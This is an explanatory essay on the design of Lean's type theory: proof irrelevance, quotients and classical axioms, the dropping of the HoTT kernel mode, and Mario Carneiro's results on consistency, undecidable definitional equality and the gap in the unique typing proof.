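# Leonardo de Moura's design of Lean's type theory: proof irrelevance, quotients and classical logic

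## What did de Moura build into Lean's logic?

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people and AI systems write mathematics in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013, according to *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2020), a paper by the contributors to Lean's main library. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks each definition and proof against fixed rules. These rules are a version of the calculus of inductive constructions, the type theory behind the older proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). Arguments about Lean's logic mostly concern what it adds to that theory. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, has built-in quotients, and offers classical axioms in its standard library.

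De Moura came from automated reasoning, where he had built Z3, a solver that tries to settle a problem with no human help. In *Combining the Worlds of Automated and Interactive Theorem Proving In Lean*, an episode of the podcast Building Better Systems, he recalled that Lean's first goal was a library to connect solvers with systems such as F*, a programming language with a much richer type system than Z3's, without losing information in translation. At first he also leaned towards higher-order logic, a simpler foundation in which types cannot mention values, because it is much easier to implement. He says in The Peterman Pod's *Creator of Lean* (2026) that Jeremy Avigad, Lean's first user, changed his mind by convincing him that higher-order logic would never attract serious mathematicians. De Moura also likes dependent type theory itself, which he calls a "very small language that is so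 expressive". Neither interview covers proof irrelevance or quotients, so the reasons for those have to come from Lean's documentation and papers he co-wrote.

### Terms, types and the kernel

Lean's basic objects are terms, and every meaningful term has a type. The number 3 has type Nat, the natural numbers, and the doubling function has type Nat → Nat. The Lean Language Reference's *The Type System* suggests thinking of types as sets and terms as their elements. Types are also terms, and they can depend on values, which is why the theory is called dependent type theory. For example, Fin n, the type of natural numbers below n, is a different type for each n.

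Statements are also types. If p is a proposition, a term of type p is a proof of p. A proof of p → q is a function that turns proofs of p into proofs of q, and a proof of "for all n, P n" is a function that takes n and returns a proof of P n. The kernel therefore checks a proof by inferring the term's type and comparing it with the theorem's statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, points out that this makes it harmless to find proofs with arbitrarily complicated software, since the kernel still has to check the result.

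Because types in Lean are terms, they need types of their own. A single type of all types would lead to a contradiction, so Lean has an infinite hierarchy of universes: Prop, the type of propositions, then Type, Type 1, Type 2 and so on. In the kernel, these are Sort 0, Sort 1, Sort 2 and so on, and each Sort n has type Sort (n+1).

Prop gets special treatment on this ladder. Normally a function type has to sit at least as high as the types it ranges over. Prop is exempt, and the word for this is impredicative: a statement that quantifies over any type, however large, is still a member of Prop. The kernel implements this with an operation on universe levels. If A is in Sort u and B is in Sort v, then the type "for all x in A, B" is in Sort (imax u v), where

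- imax u v = 0 if v = 0,
- imax u v = max(u, v) otherwise.

So "for all x and y in Sort 3, Nat" is in Sort 4, but "for all x and y in Sort 3, True" is in Prop. A theorem about all groups in a large universe is therefore still a proposition.

New types mostly come from inductive declarations, in which the user lists the ways to construct an element. Nat has two constructors, zero and succ (successor). From that list Lean generates a recursor, the one basic tool for using elements of the type. To define a function F on Nat, you give the recursor a starting value z and a step s, and it comes with two computation rules:

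- F(zero) ≡ z
- F(succ n) ≡ s(n, F(n))

If z and s are proofs, the same recursor is the principle of induction. In the slides *The Lean Theorem Prover*, de Moura (2015) also defines "and", "or", "there exists" and equality as inductive types, each in a line or two.

Writing recursors by hand is tedious, so users write recursive equations with pattern matching, as in an ordinary functional language. Coq's kernel handles such definitions directly, so it needs fixpoints, match expressions and a termination checker. Lean's kernel has none of these. The system description *The Lean Theorem Prover*, by de Moura, Kong and colleagues, reports that a compiler outside the kernel turns recursive equations into recursors. A mistake in that compiler can produce a term that the kernel rejects, but it cannot by itself produce a false theorem. The 2015 kernel had about 6,000 lines of C++ for its core layer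 and 700 more for inductive types.

Much of the design depends on the difference between two kinds of equality. The kernel checks definitional equality, written a ≡ b here, by itself, using computation and fixed rules. Propositional equality, a = b, is a statement that needs a proof. Addition in Lean recurses on its second argument, so n + 0 ≡ n holds by computation, but proving 0 + n = n requires induction. Propositional equality is itself an inductive type with a single constructor, refl, which proves x = x. Whenever a ≡ b, refl also proves a = b. The converse fails, since 0 + n = n is provable but does not hold definitionally. Making more terms definitionally equal saves users work but gives the kernel more to check.

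### Proof irrelevance

The rule is short:

> If p : Prop, h : p and h′ : p, then h ≡ h′.

Any two proofs of the same proposition are definitionally equal. To apply this rule, the kernel finds the types of the two terms and checks that those types are propositions and that they agree. It does not have to compare the proofs themselves.

Fin n shows why proof irrelevance is useful. An element of Fin 5 is a pair ⟨k, h⟩ of a number k and a proof h that k < 5. Suppose one part of a library produces ⟨3, h⟩ by direct calculation and another produces ⟨3, h′⟩ through a long argument. The numbers agree and h ≡ h′, so the pairs are the same element and no further proof is needed. Without the rule, someone would first have to prove that h = h′. That is doable for "less than", but the same task would arise for every type that bundles data with a condition, and such types are common in mathematics. The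 compiler also erases proofs, according to *Inductive Types* in the Lean Language Reference, so a number bundled with a proof about it takes no more memory than the number alone.

Proof irrelevance restricts how Lean can use a proof. For example, you can prove the proposition True ∨ True from either the left side or the right side. Suppose Lean allowed a function f that returns the Boolean true for a left proof and false for a right one. The two proofs are definitionally equal, so f would have to return the same value for both, which would make true equal to false and the whole system inconsistent.

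So the recursor of an inductive proposition can normally produce only further proofs, never data. There is one exception, subsingleton elimination, for propositions that have at most one proof by their form. In a discussion that Cheung (2024) opened on the Lean community's chat, Joachim Breitner quoted the exact condition from Mario Carneiro's *The Type Theory of Lean*. It has two parts:

- The proposition has at most one constructor.
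- Each non-recursive argument of that constructor is either a proof of some proposition or appears directly in the constructor's output type.

The test looks only at the shape of the declaration, and nobody has to prove anything to pass it. Here is how it sorts the usual cases:

| Proposition | Constructors | Can a proof of it build data? |
|---|---|---|
| False | none | Yes, there is no case to handle |
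| True | one, without arguments | Yes |
| p ∧ q | one, taking two proofs | Yes |
| x = y | one, refl, whose only argument x is visible in the type x = x | Yes |
| p ∨ q | two | No |
| ∃ x, P x | one, taking a witness and a proof | No, the type does not show which witness |

Equality is the case that matters most in practice. Because x = y passes the test, a proof of it can convert an element of C(x) into an element of C(y), for any family of types C. For example, a proof that m + n = n + m can convert a vector of length m + n into one of length n + m. If equality failed the test, it could be used only inside proofs and not to convert data.

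Together, the exception and proof irrelevance let the kernel drop any conversion along a proof h of x = x when it computes, because h is definitionally equal to refl. De Moura and colleagues say that axiom K, the principle that x = x has only the trivial proof, "computes" in Lean when proof irrelevance is on. Mario Carneiro (2025) calls this "anti-HoTT" in his slides, because homotopy type theory depends on two things being equal in several ways.

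### Quotients

Mathematicians often want to treat different things as equal: integers with the same remainder, fractions with the same value, lists with the same entries in another order. Lean has primitive constants for this. Given a type A and any relation r on A, they are:

- **Quot r**, a new type.
- **mk**, which sends each a in A to an element mk a of Quot r.
- **lift**, which takes a function f : A → B and a proof H that f(x) = f(y) whenever r x y, and returns a function lift f H from Quot r to B.
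- **ind**, which proves a property of every element of Quot r from a proof that it holds for every mk a.

These four constants come with a computation rule, lift f H (mk a) ≡ f a, which the kernel applies automatically. The constants and the rule do not by themselves make any two elements equal. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* observes that all of this would still hold if Quot r were just A and lift returned f, which is why Lean does not count the constants as axioms. A separate axiom, **Quot.sound**, states that if r a b, then mk a = mk b.

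The integers modulo 2 are an example. Let r x y mean that x and y leave the same remainder on division by 2, and let f(x) be true if that remainder is 0 and false otherwise. The function f respects r because its value depends only on the remainder, and H is the proof of this. The function lift f H then applies to elements of the quotient. The kernel computes lift f H (mk 7) ≡ f(7) ≡ false on its own. Quot.sound gives mk 3 = mk 7 because both numbers are odd, but this equality is only propositional. Like 3 and 7, mk 3 and mk 7 are still definitionally distinct, so the kernel never has to decide whether r holds.

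The function g(x), which is true when x > 5, does not lift. It gives false on 3 and true on 7, although r relates them, so no proof H exists. The restriction is necessary because a lifted g would turn mk 3 = mk 7 into false = true.

The older approach is to keep working in A and track the equivalence relation by hand. A type paired with such a relation is called a setoid. Every function still needs a proof that it respects the relation, but a user can write one that doesn't, and a proof of x ~ y doesn't let the user replace x with y in an arbitrary expression as a proof of x = y does. The Lean Language Reference's *Quotients* describes both problems. With Quot, the user proves once for each function that it respects the relation, when lifting it, and then works with ordinary equality and all its automation. The mathlib Community say they use quotients heavily to avoid setoids. Their examples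 include multisets (lists up to permutation), quotient groups, tensor products and the completion that produces the real numbers.

Besides setoids, there are two other alternatives to a built-in quotient type. One could define the quotient as the set of equivalence classes, as a textbook would, but then defining a function out of it takes non-computational reasoning. Or one could pick a canonical representative of each class. This is the better choice for the integers modulo 2, where the representatives are 0 and 1 and the type is Fin 2. Equal elements are then even definitionally equal, thanks to proof irrelevance. According to the Lean Language Reference, a quotient built by hand from representatives can be easier to work with than the built-in kind and can compute better, and Lean's own integers can be thought of as a quotient of pairs of natural numbers built in this way. But not every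 quotient can be built by hand, so a general construction is still useful. One limitation of Quot is that it is not an inductive type, so an inductive declaration cannot contain a quotient of the type it is defining.

### Function extensionality from quotients

Function extensionality is the principle that two functions are equal if they have equal values on every input. Most mathematicians would use it without noticing, but in dependent type theories it is often an axiom. In Lean it is a theorem, proved using quotients. The proof starts with two functions f and g from A to B such that f(x) = g(x) for every x.

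1. Define a relation E on functions from A to B: E h k means that h(x) = k(x) for every x.
2. Form the quotient Quot E.
3. Fix x and consider the map that sends a function h to its value h(x). This map respects E, by the definition of E, so it lifts to Quot E.
4. Do this for every x at once. The result is a function app, which takes an element q of Quot E and returns an ordinary function from A to B.
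5. Compute app (mk f). By the computation rule it is the function x ↦ f(x), and that is definitionally equal to f. Likewise app (mk g) ≡ g.
6. By assumption E f g holds, so Quot.sound gives mk f = mk g.
7. Apply app to both sides: app (mk f) = app (mk g). By step 5 this is f = g.

Step 5 works only because the computation rule is definitional. Lean has to apply the rule inside the body of a function, under the "x ↦". If lift f H (mk a) = f a were merely a theorem, we would know that the two functions agree at each x, but we would need function extensionality, which is what we are trying to prove, to conclude that they are equal.

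In *Proving funext using quotients*, Riccardo Brasca (2023) rebuilt the quotient constants by hand, with the computation rule as a propositional equality, and found that his proof of function extensionality still relied on Lean's built-in Quot.sound. He suspected that the official proof worked because Lean's rule is definitional. Carneiro replied that he was "pretty sure this use is essential". He added that quotients with only a propositional rule are the ones from maths class, and that building those already requires function extensionality. The kernel's extra reduction rule therefore adds to the logic, and it allows function extensionality to be proved instead of assumed as an axiom.

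### The remaining axioms and the 2015 kernel

Besides Quot.sound, Lean's standard library has two axioms. Propositional extensionality, or propext, makes equivalent propositions equal:

> propext : (a ↔ b) → a = b

Propositional extensionality lets a user replace a proposition with an equivalent one in any context. Together with function extensionality, it also makes two sets with the same members equal, if a set is a predicate on a type. Lean's *Propositions* calls the axiom "relatively uncontroversial" and notes that it is valid without classical logic.

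The other axiom is a good deal stronger:

> Classical.choice : Nonempty A → A

Nonempty A is the proposition that A has an element. Its constructor takes an element of A as an argument, but the type Nonempty A doesn't specify which one, so it fails the subsingleton test and its recursor cannot return the element. Classical.choice produces an element of A anyway. It resembles the forbidden function on True ∨ True, but it avoids the contradiction because the element it returns need not be the one used in the proof. A proof of Nonempty Nat built from 0 and one built from 1 are definitionally equal, so choice gives the same number for both, and nothing in the logic determines which number that is. This leaves nothing to compute, so Lean requires users to mark data built this way as noncomputable. Choice, propext and function extensionality together imply excluded middle, the principle that every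 proposition is true or false.

A proof need not use any of the three axioms, and the command #print axioms lists the ones that a given theorem depends on. In 2015, de Moura and colleagues listed the optional axioms as propositional completeness (every proposition equals True or False), function extensionality, and strong indefinite description, a form of choice. Propositional completeness already implies excluded middle. In the present set, function extensionality is a theorem rather than an axiom, and a user who avoids Classical.choice avoids classical logic. However, a natural number whose definition uses propext or Quot.sound may fail to reduce to a numeral inside the kernel.

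In 2015, parts of Lean's kernel were optional, as well as its axioms. De Moura and colleagues described a kernel with settings for whether to include an impredicative Prop and whether to make Prop proof-irrelevant. Without an impredicative Prop, the kernel implemented a version of Martin-Löf type theory, an older constructive system. De Moura's slides list "Proof irrelevance is optional" under the heading of a flexible kernel. The standard library had both settings on and was meant for both constructive and classical users, while a separate library for homotopy type theory had both off.

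## Why did Lean drop its homotopy type theory mode?

Homotopy type theory (HoTT) starts from much the same rules as Lean but interprets them geometrically. A type is a space, its elements are points, and a proof of x = y is a path from x to y. There can be many different paths between two points, so it matters which proof of an equality you have. Proof irrelevance conflicts with this because it treats all proofs of the same equality as equal. Lean 2 (2015) therefore had a second kernel mode for HoTT users. Lean 3 dropped that mode, and Lean 4 did not bring it back.

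### What people built in the second mode

As Floris van Doorn's 2015 blog post on Lean describes, the HoTT mode had no Prop, so an equality x = y was a member of Type, like any other data. The HoTT library assumed univalence, the axiom that equalities between two types correspond to equivalences (roughly, functions with inverses) between them.

HoTT users also need higher inductive types, whose declarations list paths as well as points. The circle has one point, base, and one path, loop, from base to itself. Going round twice is a different path from going round once. The HoTT kernel had only two such types built in. One was a quotient that, unlike Lean's Quot, takes a type R x y for each pair of points x and y and adds a separate path from x to y for every element of R x y. If you start with a single point and let R be Bool, you get two different loops, p and q. Adding a path between "p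 then q" and "q then p" gives the torus.

*Homotopy Type Theory in Lean* (van Doorn, von Raumer and Buchholtz, 2017) describes a library of 30,400 lines, about the size of Coq's HoTT library at the time (29,800). It covered almost all of the homotopy theory chapter of the HoTT Book, the field's standard text. Its results included a proof that π₃(S²), the third homotopy group of the ordinary sphere, is the integers. Roughly, this group classifies the ways of mapping a three-dimensional sphere into a two-dimensional one. The library also contained a good deal of category theory, and work towards the Serre spectral sequence, a major tool of algebraic topology, was under way in a separate repository. The paper thanks de Moura for "all the times" he fixed the kernel to accommodate the library, so he was supporting HoTT users in practice.

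Supporting the homotopy type theory mode required a second library. In the comments under his post, van Doorn said that the developers had first planned a single library for both modes, but even simple theorems about numbers differed between the two. In the standard library, n ≤ m is equivalent to the proposition "n = m or n < m", while the HoTT library uses a type whose elements record which of the two holds. Van Doorn ported files by hand, with a small script to translate notation.

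### How univalence makes true equal to false

Univalence and Lean's standard logic contradict each other, and Bool is enough to show it.

1. The identity function and negation are both equivalences from Bool to Bool.
2. Univalence turns them into two proofs of Bool = Bool. Call them p and q. Converting a Boolean along p leaves it alone, and converting it along q negates it. So true becomes true along p and false along q.
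3. In Lean, Bool = Bool is a proposition, so p ≡ q by proof irrelevance.
4. Converting true along p must then give the same result as converting it along q. Hence true = false.

Step 2 uses subsingleton elimination because the conversion builds a Boolean from a proof. Without subsingleton elimination, p and q could only be used to prove other propositions, and the argument could not continue.

Keeping Lean's own equality and defining a second one, Path x y, as an inductive type in Type does not remove the contradiction, even though proof irrelevance does not apply to Path directly. Reid Barton and van Doorn explained why in *HoTT*, a thread Kevin Buzzard opened on the Lean community's chat in 2019. One can write a function f from Path x y to x = y and a function g in the other direction, and prove g(f(s)) = s for every path s. Given two paths s and t, f(s) and f(t) prove the same proposition,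 so f(s) ≡ f(t). Applying g gives s = t, and this step causes the problem because g turns a proof into data.

Another idea is to apply proof irrelevance only to types that have at most one element in HoTT. Mike Shulman, a HoTT researcher, showed in a comment on van Doorn's post why this fails too. Fix a point a and consider all pairs (y, s), where s is a path from a to y. You can shrink any such path by sliding its far end back to a, so in HoTT every pair is provably equal to (a, refl). If the kernel treated that equality as definitional, then (a, s) ≡ (a, refl) for every loop s at a, and so s ≡ refl. Every loop would then be trivial, including those on the circle.

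The remaining option is to remove subsingleton elimination from the kernel. When Massot (2018), in *Proof irrelevance*, asked whether Lean should care about a paper along these lines, Gabriel Ebner, a Lean developer, objected that "you can't even cast along equations". This is a serious drawback for ordinary mathematics, which often requires converting data such as vectors along an equality.

Lean's axiom of choice also conflicts with univalence. Classical.choice picks an element of Bool, and converting that element along q, the equality Bool = Bool that univalence gives from negation, would have to return the same element. But negation swaps true and false. Weaker forms of choice are compatible with univalence, as van Doorn pointed out in the 2019 thread, so a HoTT user can still work classically.

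### Who gave which reasons

The contradiction explains why Lean needed two modes, but not why Lean 3 kept only one. Sebastian Ullrich, who contributed to Lean from version 2 and built Lean 4 with de Moura, gives the fullest explanation in his doctoral thesis, *An Extensible Theorem Proving Frontend* (2023). He gives three reasons: concern about how to write efficient tactics without proof irrelevance, the duplicated code this led to, and uncertainty about which version of HoTT to support.

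A tactic is a program that constructs a proof for the user. If all proofs of an equality are interchangeable, a tactic's developer can change how it finds them without breaking anything that depends on the result. In HoTT the choice of proof can matter a great deal. Van Doorn recalled in the chat thread that he once had to reprove some inequalities between natural numbers because a function he had defined by recursion on the original proofs did not compute well. As for duplication, Barton argued that two incompatible foundations mean three systems to maintain, because the neutral part that is valid in both also needs maintenance.

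The uncertainty was between "book" HoTT and cubical type theory. In book HoTT, univalence is an axiom with no computation rule, so a Boolean defined with its help may never reduce to true or false. Cubical type theory, then new, changes the underlying rules so that univalence is a theorem and computes. Lean 2 had the book version, and van Doorn avoided univalence in many definitions because it did not compute. Keeping the mode could have meant maintaining a system that its users would soon leave for cubical type theory.

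Van Doorn and colleagues gave more technical reasons in 2017. Lean 3's package for defining functions needed axiom K, and its virtual machine, which runs programs and tactics, erased proofs. Ebner later recalled that the virtual machine was the immediate reason. In HoTT, a proof of x = y may be something the machine has to run, such as the negation of a Boolean, which it cannot do if the proof has been erased.

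These accounts all come from people other than de Moura. In an interview with Gigante (2026), *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, he says that Lean 2 had "maybe thirty users" and no good tactic framework, so he added an interpreter that let people write tactics in Lean itself. This fits Ebner's account, because those tactics ran on the virtual machine, but de Moura doesn't mention HoTT or say how he weighed losing it. Buzzard wrote in 2022 that, as he understood it, de Moura felt univalence made the system complex and unintuitive to use and maintain. After Ebner replied, Buzzard called this a "muddled recollection" of one conversation. I trust Ullrich's list most, as he was a close collaborator and wrote it about six years after the event.

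### Buzzard's challenge

The loss also affected HoTT users' work outside homotopy theory. Under univalence, isomorphic structures are equal, so anything proved about one holds for the other with no further work. In *Why dependent type theory?*, Altenkirch (2020) granted that Lean's proof-irrelevant equality is a nice feature for reasoning about sets, but objected that it fails for reasoning about structures, which he considers the main strength of HoTT. He wanted a tactic to simulate proof irrelevance for sets without changing the foundations.

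Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user. In *doing "all of pure mathematics" in type theory* (Buzzard, 2019), he asked the HoTT mailing list how their systems would handle, in practice, the statements of theorems in recent issues of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He had in mind subjects such as Hodge theory and the cohomology of algebraic varieties, with classical logic and the axiom of choice assumed.

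Steve Awodey, one of HoTT's founders, pointed Buzzard to van Doorn's work on spectral sequences. Buzzard replied that he was not surprised that homotopy theory is nice in homotopy type theory, and that he was asking about everything else. Thierry Coquand suggested UniMath, a univalent library in Coq, and said that the system is compatible with classical logic and choice. Buzzard saw a huge amount of category theory there but asked about schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, which Lean users had already formalised. He acknowledged that Lean's own library did not yet contain a proof that the derivative of sine is cosine.

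Noah Snyder objected that Buzzard was comparing a proof assistant with an abstract theory, but conceded that no existing implementation of HoTT was practical in the way Buzzard wanted. Using Coq for HoTT meant giving up its standard library and many of its tactics. In HoTT's favor, Snyder pointed out that moving a theorem between isomorphic groups takes tedious bookkeeping in ordinary type theory and none in HoTT. Buzzard agreed that this was a "particularly nasty" problem in Lean. Mathematicians expect any standard property of a ring to hold for every isomorphic ring, even if they don't know the property's definition, but Lean could not deduce this automatically. Buzzard hoped that a tactic would eventually do it.

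Bas Spitters replied that HoTT, with classical logic for sets, seemed the most natural foundation for the mathematics published in the *Annals*. Buzzard agreed that it might be, but he thought the software was still "a bit more hacky" and that mathematicians needed high-level tactics.

So the disagreement was largely about tools, but a mathematical difficulty also came up in the parallel chat thread. Van Doorn's thesis called it an open problem whether HoTT can construct Grassmannians, the spaces of subspaces of a vector space, as types in the homotopical sense. Barton explained that one can build them from the real numbers, as in Lean, but nobody knew how to connect the result to HoTT's built-in notion of space. Without that connection, he said, there is no K-theory, a central part of modern topology.

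A year later Commelin (2020), in *Previous discussions on Lean and HoTT*, said that he found univalence enticing but that its proponents had to show it was useful. HoTT's recent successes are still mostly in homotopy theory. *Theorem prover Arend* (2026) reports a formalisation, partly with AI help, of all the synthetic homotopy theory in the HoTT Book. *Autoformalizing the calculation of π₃(S²)* (2026) tests an AI agent on the theorem that van Doorn and colleagues had proved in Lean 2, and notes that HoTT libraries provide much less training data than mathlib. Neither result answers Buzzard's question about the rest of mathematics.

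### HoTT without a HoTT kernel

People who wanted to keep using Lean for HoTT worked around the kernel. Ebner wrote a checker for the Lean 3 library hott3, which reused material from Lean 2. The user marks a definition as belonging to HoTT, and the checker raises an error if the definition uses subsingleton elimination, even though the kernel has accepted it. Van Doorn (2017) explains in *HoTT in Lean 3* that Prop remains available for writing tactics, but the HoTT library does not use it.

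This recovers book HoTT along with Lean 3's tactic language, but univalence still does not compute. Standard tactics such as *rw* and *simp* rely on proof irrelevance, so Ebner had to write replacements. Anyone who leaves off the mark can derive a contradiction, so users have to trust the checker as well as the kernel. Van Doorn was "quite certain" that the restricted system is consistent with univalence, but he did not offer a proof.

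rzrn (2018), in *Ground Zero*, does the same for Lean 4 with a port of Ebner's checker. For example, it rejects the usual proof that any two proofs of a = b are equal. Most of its higher inductive types, including the circle and the spheres, come from Lean's own quotients, whose computation rules still work. Others need a trick in which the author hides a type's original induction principle and exports a safe one. In 2022 the author described the library as smaller than hott3.

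*HoTTLean* (Hua, Awodey and colleagues, 2025) instead represents the terms and rules of a HoTT fragment as data inside Lean. Equality in the fragment is therefore syntax, and Lean's proof irrelevance does not apply to it. The fragment has univalence only for sets, meaning types whose elements are equal in at most one way. Its intended model interprets each type as a groupoid, a collection of objects joined by reversible arrows that represent equalities. In the groupoid of sets, Bool has two distinct arrows to itself, the identity and negation.

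*HoTTLean*, a project by Awodey, Carneiro and colleagues, is meant to turn a HoTT proof into an ordinary theorem about mathlib's groupoids, which neither hott3 nor Ground Zero can do. By 2026 the project's page listed a finished groupoid construction for function, pair and identity types, and a small proof assistant for working inside that fragment. HoTTLean did not yet support ordinary or higher inductive types, so it could not import Ground Zero's theorems. Groupoids also cannot represent distinct paths between paths, so the calculation of π₃(S²) from Lean 2 cannot be done in this model.

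## What has Mario Carneiro shown about Lean's type theory?

Mario Carneiro's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), gives the first formal description of the rules that Lean's kernel enforces. It builds a model of Lean's logic in which types are ordinary sets, and proves that the rules are consistent relative to set theory. It also proves that no program can decide definitional equality in every case. Carneiro later found an error in the thesis's proof of a third result, unique typing.

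### The set-theoretic model

A logic is consistent if nobody can prove False in it. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent Lean cannot prove its own consistency, so the best available result is a relative one, that Lean is consistent if some better-studied theory is. As that theory, Carneiro used ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built below it satisfy all the ZFC axioms. ZFC cannot prove that any exist, but set theorists often assume them.

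Carneiro's slides describe the translation from Lean into sets:

- A type becomes a set and its terms become elements. Function types become sets of functions.
- A false proposition becomes the empty set ∅, and a true one becomes a set with a single element, {•}.
- Prop becomes the two-element set {∅, {•}}.
- Type n becomes the collection of all sets below the n-th inaccessible cardinal, counting from 0.

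Carneiro's model interprets every proof of a true proposition as the same element •, so proof irrelevance holds automatically. Under Lean's axioms, a proposition must have either no elements or exactly one, because proof irrelevance allows at most one and excluded middle, which follows from choice, rules out any third case.

Most of the soundness proof consists of checking, rule by rule, that the interpretation maps every term of type A to an element of the set for A, and definitionally equal terms to the same element. It maps False to the empty set, which has no elements, so False has no proof.

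A single proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. Lean is therefore consistent if, for every n, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. The converse also holds, because Lean can build a model of each of these set theories. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, strengthens this result by showing that Lean and the matching set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns natural numbers and sets of natural numbers.

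The theorem covers Lean with propext, Quot.sound and choice. Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, notes that the theory without these axioms is less well studied, although removing axioms cannot create a contradiction. A more serious limit is that Carneiro's 2019 thesis describes Lean 3. Its proof does not directly apply to the extra rules in Lean 4's kernel, such as the rule that a structure is definitionally equal to the tuple of its fields. Ullrich's thesis covers some of the changes.

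### Why definitional equality is undecidable

The undecidability proof uses accessibility, the notion Lean relies on for recursion that does not simply follow a type's constructors. For a relation <, the proposition Acc x has one constructor:

> intro : (for all y < x, Acc y) → Acc x

An element x is accessible if everything below it is. A proof of Acc x justifies recursion from x downwards because no infinite descent from x is possible. Acc meets the conditions for subsingleton elimination, so a function can compute data by recursion on such a proof.

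One can also undo the constructor, since any h : Acc x gives a function inv h that returns a proof of Acc y for each y < x. Then intro (inv h) is another proof of Acc x, so h ≡ intro (inv h) by proof irrelevance. The recursion can therefore always take another step, even when h is only a variable.

Carneiro uses this to encode the halting problem. Take the natural numbers with the order reversed, so that 1 counts as "below" 0, 2 as below 1, and so on. Then 0 is not accessible, but one can still assume a proof h₀ of Acc 0, and the typing rules apply under a false assumption as they do under any other. Now pick a Turing machine M and define f by recursion on the proof:

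- f(n, h) ≡ f(n+1, h′) if M runs for at least n steps, where h′ is the proof of Acc (n+1) that inv extracts from h
- f(n, h) ≡ 0 otherwise

If M halts, f(0, h₀) unfolds to 0 in finitely many steps, so f(0, h₀) ≡ 0. If M runs forever, the unfolding continues forever without reaching 0. A program that decided definitional equality would therefore decide whether M halts, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every machine. (Carneiro's slide reverses the condition, which appears to be a mistake and does not affect the argument.) Because types can contain terms like f(0, h₀), type checking is also undecidable.

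### Why the kernel's test is not transitive

The kernel uses a weaker test. It is supposed to accept only definitionally equal pairs, but it rejects some of those pairs as well. In particular, it does not replace a variable h with intro (inv h) to continue a computation.

For example, let g be a function that is defined by recursion on a proof of Acc x and always returns 0, and let h be a variable of type Acc x.

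| Question | Kernel's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| g(h) ≡ g(intro (inv h))? | Yes | Same function, applied to two proofs of the same proposition |
| g(intro (inv h)) ≡ 0? | Yes | The recursor's computation rule applies to intro |
| g(h) ≡ 0? | No | h is a variable, so the recursor is stuck |

For some propositions, the kernel has a shortcut that Vaishnav (2025) describes in *Lean4Less* as "K-like reduction". If the proposition's only constructor takes no arguments beyond those visible in the type, as with equality, the kernel replaces the variable with that constructor and continues reducing. The constructor of Acc takes a further argument, so the shortcut does not apply. Extending it to Acc would bring back the endless unfolding.

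The incompleteness also means that a term can pass the type checker and then fail to type-check after one step of computation. Carneiro calls such problems extremely rare and says that users can get round them by inserting identity functions, which guide the kernel through the intermediate step. In Cheung's thread, Buzzard said he had never seen one "in real life", while Chris Hughes thought they happened quite a lot with the recursor of Acc and almost nowhere else. These reports are compatible, since most mathematicians rarely make the kernel compute with that recursor.

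### Computation that never ends

Carneiro's thesis left open whether computation in Lean always terminates, apart from the endless unfolding of Acc, which the kernel does not perform. Abel and Coquand (2020) showed in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* that it does not always terminate. One of their counterexamples needs no axiom except propext and uses the proposition T, defined as "for every proposition A, A implies A".

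1. Define δ : T → T. It takes a proof z of T, applies z to the proposition T → T and the identity function, and applies the result to z itself. Since Prop is impredicative, T quantifies over all propositions, including T → T.
2. Define ω : T. It takes a proposition A and a proof of A. Both A and T → T are then true, so propext makes them equal, and ω converts δ along that equality into a proof of A.
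3. Compute δ(ω). By step 1 it becomes ω(T → T, identity) applied to ω. The first part is δ, converted along a proof that T → T equals itself. The kernel drops such a conversion without inspecting the proof, which leaves δ(ω) again.

The loop does not threaten consistency, since δ(ω) only proves T, which is true. But it can affect ordinary data: *Lean4Lean* gives an example of a number computed from a looping proof, where checking that the number equals 1 never finishes. In practice, limits on depth and time stop many such loops. Carneiro's checker stops after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough to check all of mathlib.

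The loop needs an impredicative Prop, proof irrelevance and subsingleton elimination together. When Abel and Coquand published the example, Agda and Coq had recently added a universe of proof-irrelevant propositions in which an equality proof cannot be used to convert data. Gaëtan Gilbert had proved that computation terminates and type checking is decidable with such a universe, provided it is not impredicative.

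### The error in the unique typing proof

Unique typing is the property that any two types of the same term are definitionally equal. Carneiro announced a proof of it on the Lean chat (*unique typing*, 2018) and said one consequence was that nobody can prove that Type has type Type. The proof was informal, and he thought it subtle enough to be worth formalising. When he tried, he found a gap in it, which he explains in the Lean4Lean paper in the TYPES 2025 proceedings.

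The difficulty is that typing and definitional equality depend on each other. Typing uses definitional equality because a term of type A also has type B if A ≡ B. Definitional equality uses typing because proof irrelevance applies only to two terms that are proofs of the same proposition. Carneiro tried to remove this circularity with levels. At level 0, two types are equal only if they are identical. At level n+1, a proof of equality may use typings from level n. He then argued by induction on the level.

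Computation complicates this because it substitutes terms for variables. Suppose a term e contains a variable x and has a typing of level i, and we replace x with a term e′ that has a typing of level j. The proof assumed that the result has level max(i, j), but in general it only has level i + j, because the typing of e may use x underneath i layers and the substitution adds the j layers of e′ below those. With i = j = 2, the proof needs level 2 and gets level 4. Carneiro says that these levels cannot respect substitution, so the argument needs a new idea, not just a more careful lemma.

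Unique typing is therefore now a conjecture, though Carneiro still believes it. Some related claims are also now conjectures, such as that A → B ≡ A′ → B′ implies A ≡ A′ and B ≡ B′. Consistency is unaffected because the thesis also shows how to construct the set model without unique typing. The missing proofs matter for proving the type checker correct, since some of the kernel's optimisations depend on these conjectures.

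MetaRocq, a similar project for Rocq, is easier because Rocq's definitional equality does not refer to types. Lean's definitional equality has to refer to them because its proof irrelevance rule, which saves users a lot of work, applies only to terms whose type is a proposition. This is one reason Lean's theory is hard to analyse.

### What Lean4Lean has verified

Lean4Lean is a second kernel for Lean 4. Carneiro wrote it in Lean, so he can prove theorems about it. The program itself is complete and closely follows the original C++ code. It checks mathlib and its dependencies in 58.8 minutes, compared with 44.5 minutes for the original.

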